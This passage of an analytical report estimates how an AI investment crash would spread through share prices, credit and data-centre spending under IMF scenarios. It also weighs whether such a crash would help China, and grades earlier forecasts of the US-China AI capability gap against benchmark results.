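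The formula also omits factors that would reduce the loss. China is the other large buyer, and its orders might hold up. Together, China and the United States took more than 75% of net AI-related imports in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. Chipmakers with long waiting lists could also keep their factories busy for months after the first cancellations, which might absorb much of the loss in a short slump. In a long slump, Taiwan's loss would probably still be larger than the formula gives.

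### Lower share prices and household wealth

Shareholders tend to spend less when share prices fall. In January 2026 the IMF put the value of the American stock market at 226% of GDP, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall in prices would therefore destroy wealth equal to 45% of GDP, against 26% in 2001. If shareholders cut their spending by two cents for every dollar lost, which is only an assumption, the total cut would equal 0.9% of American GDP.

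The IMF estimated that American shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. It still considered the danger substantial, because a few AI-related companies had driven most of the rise in share prices and because some important AI developers are not listed, so their debts are harder to see.

Foreigners own more American shares than they did ten years ago, so part of the loss would fall outside the United States. Norway, Canada and Japan would be affected because their large public investment and pension funds hold many American shares. Shares in South Korea's and Taiwan's own technology companies would also fall. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korea's main index closed 5.5% lower on 13 October 2026, during a sell-off of AI-related shares across Asia. A one-day fall does little economic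 damage, but the IMF cited recent swings in South Korean and American technology shares as an example of investors reassessing AI.

### Tighter credit

Companies increasingly borrow to build data centres. The largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years, according to *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). Georgieva, who heads the IMF, also describes circular deals, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's data centres. The cloud company can then cite the rent as revenue when it borrows to build more. If other investors stop funding the developer, the cloud company's stake loses value just as its tenant runs short of money.

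How far the trouble spreads depends on who holds the debt. A Moody's executive argues that the largest cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash. Smaller specialist companies are financially weaker, and the bonds of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, fell during the IMF's October meetings.

Tighter credit could hurt even countries without an AI industry. The IMF expects many highly indebted and poor countries to pay more for foreign loans after a crash, while selling less abroad. It also expects smaller capital inflows to economies in the AI supply chain, so Taiwan and South Korea would be affected again. Lower interest rates and a weaker dollar could reduce the harm. Central banks would probably cut rates as demand fell, though this would be harder if the war were still pushing up prices. The dollar weakens in the IMF's worst case, which would make dollar debts cheaper to repay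 in other currencies.

### Cancelled data centres abroad

American companies plan or help to operate many of the largest data centres outside the United States, and they could cut foreign projects to save cash. There is still little evidence of this. In October two Australian data-centre companies paused plans to sell shares to the public, citing market volatility, but this does not show that any construction was cancelled.

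A 20% fall in rental prices would cut a data centre's value by roughly a third, based on the Carnegie model's estimate of how revenue affects value. Companies would still finish many of the sites already under construction, because they have spent much of the money. They could more easily drop projects they have only announced.

The United Arab Emirates, India and the European Union stand to lose the most compute relative to what they already have. Britain would also be affected. The IMF raised its forecast for British growth in 2026 from 1.0% to 1.3% because of larger AI investment. The loss of GDP would be smaller than the value of the cancelled projects because servers are mostly imported, but countries would lose the full compute those projects would have provided.

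### The IMF's scenarios

A scenario is a conditional calculation. Economists start from a baseline forecast, assume changes such as a given fall in share prices and rise in borrowing costs, and run the model again. The result is the difference between the two runs.

This method doesn't estimate how likely a crash is, because the economists choose the shock themselves. Calculating an expected loss therefore requires a separate estimate of that probability. If a crash would cut world GDP by 1.1%, the expected loss is 0.22% of GDP if the chance of a crash is one in five, and 0.55% if it is one in two.

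In October 2025 the IMF (2025) warned that investment could fall sharply if AI fell short of expectations, because data centres had contributed so much to investment growth. In a scenario it published that month and restated in January 2026, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit lowered world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF added, without giving an estimate, that losses would be larger, above all in the United States and Asia, if technology investment also fell sharply, productivity was lower than expected and share prices dropped further. In its favourable case, AI raised world output by 0.3% in 2026.

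The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* describes a harsher version, in which AI or its profits fall far short of expectations, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices collapse. In its other two scenarios, AI raises productivity without much inflation, or AI works but chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so prices and interest rates rise first. The IMF adds that a destructive cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system could also destroy investors' confidence. It does not say which of the three scenarios is most likely.

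News reports give different results for the crash:

| Reported by | Measure | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* | World GDP by 2028 | 1.1% lower |
| *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* | American GDP by 2028 | 1.8% lower |
| 凤凰网, from The Wall Street Journal | World growth in 2028 | Up to 1.3 percentage points lower |
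| Daily Sabah | World GDP by 2028 | 0.4% lower |

The 1.1% and the 1.3 points can both be right, because the first is a level and the second is one year's growth. They are consistent if world GDP is still about 0.2% above the baseline in 2027, as it might be if the boom continued for a while before the crash. The 0.4% is harder to explain, but it may describe a milder case, since the IMF also published its *Global Financial Stability Report* that week.

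If the estimated losses of 1.1% of world GDP and 1.8% of US GDP are correct, 60–75% of the total loss would fall outside the United States. The range depends on whether the US share of world output is measured at market exchange rates (about a quarter) or at the purchasing-power weights that the IMF uses for its headline growth figures (about 15%). The rest of the world would lose 0.9–1.0% of its GDP on average, but a hardware exporter like Taiwan could lose several times as large a share as a country that buys little AI and has little debt.

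An IMF official said that even this fall would probably not push growth down to the level of a global recession. That statement concerns the size of the assumed shock and doesn't address how likely it is. The IMF already assumes in its baseline that AI demand will moderate, with Taiwan's growth slowing to 4.3% in 2027, so a crash would add to that slowdown.

### Would a crash help China catch up?

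Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long run. American developers short of money would raise prices, lay off staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese developers would suffer less, because they draw on state money as well as private capital and concentrate on cheaper open models. They could then win customers in developing countries, who would find it hard to switch back after building their systems on Chinese products. Chatham House presents this as one hypothetical future and accepts that the shock would hurt China too.

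Chatham House gave a plateau in the performance of language models as one reason why investors might lose faith, but American models continued to improve quickly in 2026. Investors could still grow impatient about profits, and the argument about customers does not depend on a plateau.

The counterargument is that Chinese developers would also lose capital, and would have less to copy if American developers trained fewer new models. China's leading AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they need investors or the state to pay for their next models.

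Suppose, in the toy model of a deliberate slowdown, that a crash halves the pace of American progress and that Chinese developers can advance at 60% of the old American pace with nothing to copy. If they start 6.5 months behind, they overtake American developers after about 26 months. If the crash also cuts that 60% to 45%, they get within a month of the American frontier but never pass it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the Chinese government replaces the private money that Chinese developers lose.

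A crash would also leave existing chips in place, so American companies would still have several times as much compute as Chinese ones. Rich cloud companies could buy equipment cheaply from bankrupt competitors. Developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would be at greater risk than Google, which owns its chips. The leading AI developers could still be American, but there could be fewer of them.

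Export controls would prevent Chinese companies from freely buying or renting the chips on sale. But if Nvidia's American customers stopped buying, it would have more reason to lobby for sales to China, and an American government worried about a recession might agree. Gulf investment funds could buy chips more easily, as long as Washington granted licences and oil income held up.

A crash would probably do more to help China gain users than to help it lead at the frontier. Cheap open models already exist, and a government or company in a poor country could adopt them as soon as American services became too expensive. To overtake American developers, Chinese developers would have to keep paying for larger training runs while AI investment fell worldwide.

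## How earlier forecasts of the gap have turned out

Several published claims about the gap between American and Chinese AI have reached their target dates since the start of 2025. Some failed because the author misjudged an input, such as how many chips China would have. Others got the inputs roughly right but misjudged how much capability they would produce. A few were worded so loosely that fair-minded graders could disagree about whether they came true.

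Forecasters on a public platform gave a Chinese model about a one-in-four chance of reaching the top three on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), which ranks models by users' preferences, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary first published in ChinaTalk, was more confident about China. Also in 2025, the AI Futures Project explained the compute shares behind its *AI 2027* scenario. In October 2025, the annual State of AI Report, led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that a Chinese developer would top a leaderboard. The report's team graded its own prediction in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The table also includes Asia Society's estimate of the gap and a trend line from Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026).

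| Author | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | January 2025 | 30% chance of a Chinese model in Arena's top three by October 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025 | Happened, against the odds |
| RAND | April 2025 | China will likely match American models in 2025; the US has far more compute | China about 9 ECI points behind at the end of the year; US compute lead held | Wrong on models, right on compute |
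| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Compute stays at 75% US, 15% China, 10% others through 2027; China 3–6 months behind through 2028 | 72%, about 10% and 18% in Epoch AI's count of October 2026; lag of 6–7 months that autumn | Open |
| State of AI Report | October 2025 | A Chinese developer overtakes American ones on a major leaderboard | Kimi K3 led Arena's web development ranking | Graded a hit, but a miss by its own stricter test |
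| Asia Society | Spring 2026 | The gap has shrunk to 2–3 months | 8 months in a US government evaluation that spring | Too vague to score |
| Doubleword | Mid-2026 | Open models draw level with closed ones around 3 December 2026 | Best Chinese model 18 points behind on the same index in November | Almost certainly wrong |

### Matching American models in 2025

RAND's forecast looked nearly right for about two weeks. Epoch AI's scores show how the gap moved with each release:

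| Date in 2025 | New model | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | DeepSeek R1, updated | 146.8 | 141.8 | 5 |
| 25 July | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 147.4 | 145.3 | 2 |
| 7 August | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 150.0 | 145.3 | 5 |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 145.3 | 9 |

These scores are uncertain by several points, so the July gap could have been zero. The November gap is more likely to be real, because Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-235B ends at 148.4 and the one for Gemini 3 Pro begins at 151.5. Qwen3-Max has the same score as Qwen3-235B but a much wider interval, so there is a slim chance that it matched Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models, also found in November that the best Chinese model was behind the leading American ones.

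RAND was right about compute, the main input. It put the American share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of just over six to one, although RAND's text gives the ratio as roughly ten to one. Epoch AI's later counts give ratios of about seven to one by location and 14 to one by owner.

One of RAND's smaller estimates fits Epoch AI's figures less well. RAND estimated that the silicon Huawei obtained from TSMC through a proxy amounted to about a million H100e. That silicon and the 220,000 H100e of H20s that Chinese buyers imported would alone exceed the 1.2 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply for all legal imports and domestic production through 2025. Either RAND's estimate was too high or much of the silicon had not yet gone into finished chips.

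The larger mistake was in converting compute to capability. RAND argued that a country with little compute can still give one project enough. That may be true, but no Chinese developer seems to have trained a model on the scale of GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about four times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max and 14 times as much as Qwen3-235B. Capability depends on more than compute, though. The American company xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-235B, and Grok 4 scored only two points higher. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

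RAND also didn't say which test would count as a match. If Arena counts, the forecast had already come true when RAND made it, because R1 had briefly equalled the top American model there two months earlier, in February 2025 (The Next Web 2026, citing Stanford's AI Index).

### Compute shares through 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecast has a year left to run, but so far its share for the United States looks about right, China's looks too high and everyone else's too low. The comparison with Epoch AI's data is rough because Epoch counts chips delivered since 2022, which may not match the project's definition of advanced chips.

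The project also assumed that China would begin pooling compute in 2026, until one national effort had 10% of the world total, and that the leading American developer would have 15–20%. The pooling doesn't seem to have happened. In spring 2026 Asia Society described Chinese developers as commercial rivals struggling to survive. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, while the project had assumed at most twice as much.

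Recent estimates of the lag are only slightly longer than the three to six months the project forecast, although such a large overestimate of Chinese developers' compute should have made the forecast far too short. The project probably also underestimated how much these developers would gain from fast following, which partly offset that error. If the lag is still close to six months in 2028, the forecast may look accurate even though its reasoning was wrong.

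### Which leaderboard counts?

The State of AI Report graded its prediction a hit because Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's web development ranking in July 2026, though it acknowledged that this was a lead on one task. Before the grading, its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a stricter test: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The winner had to lead a broad ranking and stay there through routine updates.

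The prediction failed by that test. Kimi K3 ranked third on the broad Artificial Analysis index at its release. That October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The prediction was much easier to fulfil because it accepted any major leaderboard and gave Arena and Artificial Analysis only as examples. If a Chinese model had an independent 10% chance of leading each of eight rankings, it would have a 57% chance of leading at least one. Real rankings overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but a forecaster should still name the ranking in advance.

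If this prediction were no longer counted as correct, the State of AI Report's overall record would fall only from 33 correct predictions out of 69 to 32. Among its ten predictions from 2025, the number correct would fall from two to one.

Tight deadlines can produce the opposite problem, in which a forecast with the right idea counts as wrong because it was too early. In 2018 the same report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 it graded this a miss. By late 2022 the United States was restricting what TSMC could make for Chinese customers.

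### Two claims from 2026

Asia Society based its estimate of two to three months on "recent market data" and did not name the models or the test. The US government's estimate of eight months came from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that on hacking tasks the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was closest to an American model released 4.3 months earlier. But scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index gave a gap of 2.9 months in July, so Asia Society's figure may describe everyday usefulness fairly well.

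Both sides have reasons to favour their own figure. Asia Society used the short gap to argue for narrower export controls. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under a White House plan to keep America ahead, according to NIST, its parent agency.

Doubleword's forecast was a straight line through past delays on the Artificial Analysis index. Doubleword measured how long open models took to match each level that closed models had reached. In June 2026, the data could include a level that closed models had reached in March only if an open model had matched it within three months. If Doubleword dated each delay from the closed model's release, leaving out slower cases would make the latest delays look too short and the line fall too steeply.

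By contrast, the best closed model's lead over the best open one on Arena had already grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

### What forecasting platforms expected

The combined estimate of the 88 forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative question fell from 28% to 24% in November 2024 and was 30% when the question closed. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it ranked third on Arena three days later, more than eight months before the deadline. The forecasters therefore had almost no time to react to the release. Events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so this one result doesn't show that they judged badly.

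R1's rank was also short-lived. Metaculus asked whether a Chinese model would have a higher Arena Score than all xAI models at the end of March 2025, and the answer was no. xAI had announced Grok 3 in February.

Another Metaculus question shows how much depends on definitions. Forecasters gave an 83% chance of a yes to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and it resolved as yes in May 2024, eight months before R1. No Chinese model had led the ECI by then, so the question must have used a much lower bar for "frontier".

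Platform forecasts about compute are rarer. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long China would take to repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's. The median forecast was 11.6 months, with half of the probability between 6.6 and 16.1 months, but only 14 people took part.

Epoch AI puts Grok 3 above the threshold, so the median date, counted from that model's announcement, was February 2026. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a Chinese model was about a seventh of the threshold. The question remains open, but China's lag on this measure was probably at least ten months, longer than its average lag in capability. Anyone who treated the two lags as equal would have underestimated the capability of Chinese models.

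In mid-May, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a Chinese company about an 8.5% chance of having the best model at the end of 2026. Kimi K3 came out two months later, so the price doesn't reflect its release. The market is open until 31 December.

### How investors and experts reacted

DeepSeek's R1 caused a worldwide fall in technology shares in early 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas neuer KI-Riese Moonshot AI fordert US-Dominanz heraus* (2026). Part of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 for $6 million, but a later analysis cited by the AI Futures Project put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 led OpenAI's o1 by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On one of them, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the lead was less than a fifth of a question.

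Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. The next day TSMC's shares fell 7% and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's were down only 1.2% that afternoon. A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, so Kimi K3 can't account for all of these falls. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one analyst's estimate that the release took $314 billion off the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company had publicly traded shares.

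Shares in China's Zhipu fell the most, by almost 30%. Investors were evidently worried about competition and prices as well as America's lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A fall in AI shares is therefore poor evidence of how far Chinese models have caught up.

Some experts also went further than the tests supported. Fortune (2026) reports that Arena's chief executive said Kimi K3's release marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. Moonshot itself acknowledged that Kimi K3 was slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with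 six and seven for the best American models. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 ranked third on another index, behind two Claude models.

Before there was enough data to calculate Kimi K3's ECI score, the blogger scaling01 recorded several guesses. Scaling01's readers expected 158–159, another commentator 157–158 and scaling01 156–157. A conversion from the Artificial Analysis index gave 158.3. The preliminary score of 155.5 was below all of these, though its interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2. At OpenAI's recent pace of improvement, the readers' overestimate equals about two and a half months of progress, or half of Kimi K3's estimated lag.

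### Single releases as evidence

Kimi K3's fall in the rankings in the weeks after its release had a precedent. When Qwen3-235B came out in July 2025, it was three to four months behind on the ECI. By the end of December, no Chinese model had clearly improved on it, so the lag had grown to more than eight months.

Famous releases are also unrepresentative. R1 and Kimi K3 attracted attention because they beat expectations, while weaker Chinese models drew little comment. Two cases are too few to show how much a forecaster should discount the next surprise, but they do suggest waiting a few weeks for independent tests and measuring the lag at times between releases as well as on release day.

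A forecast that scaling01 made just after Kimi K3's release will soon provide another case. The blogger extended each developer's trend and projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026 and that Zhipu would do so around 31 December, with intervals running until February and April 2027 respectively. Since then, the United States has restricted chip rentals, Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model has reportedly slipped to mid-2027. If both developers miss those dates, the error may be in scaling01's assumption that Chinese developers' access to compute would continue as before, rather than in the trend lines as originally drawn.
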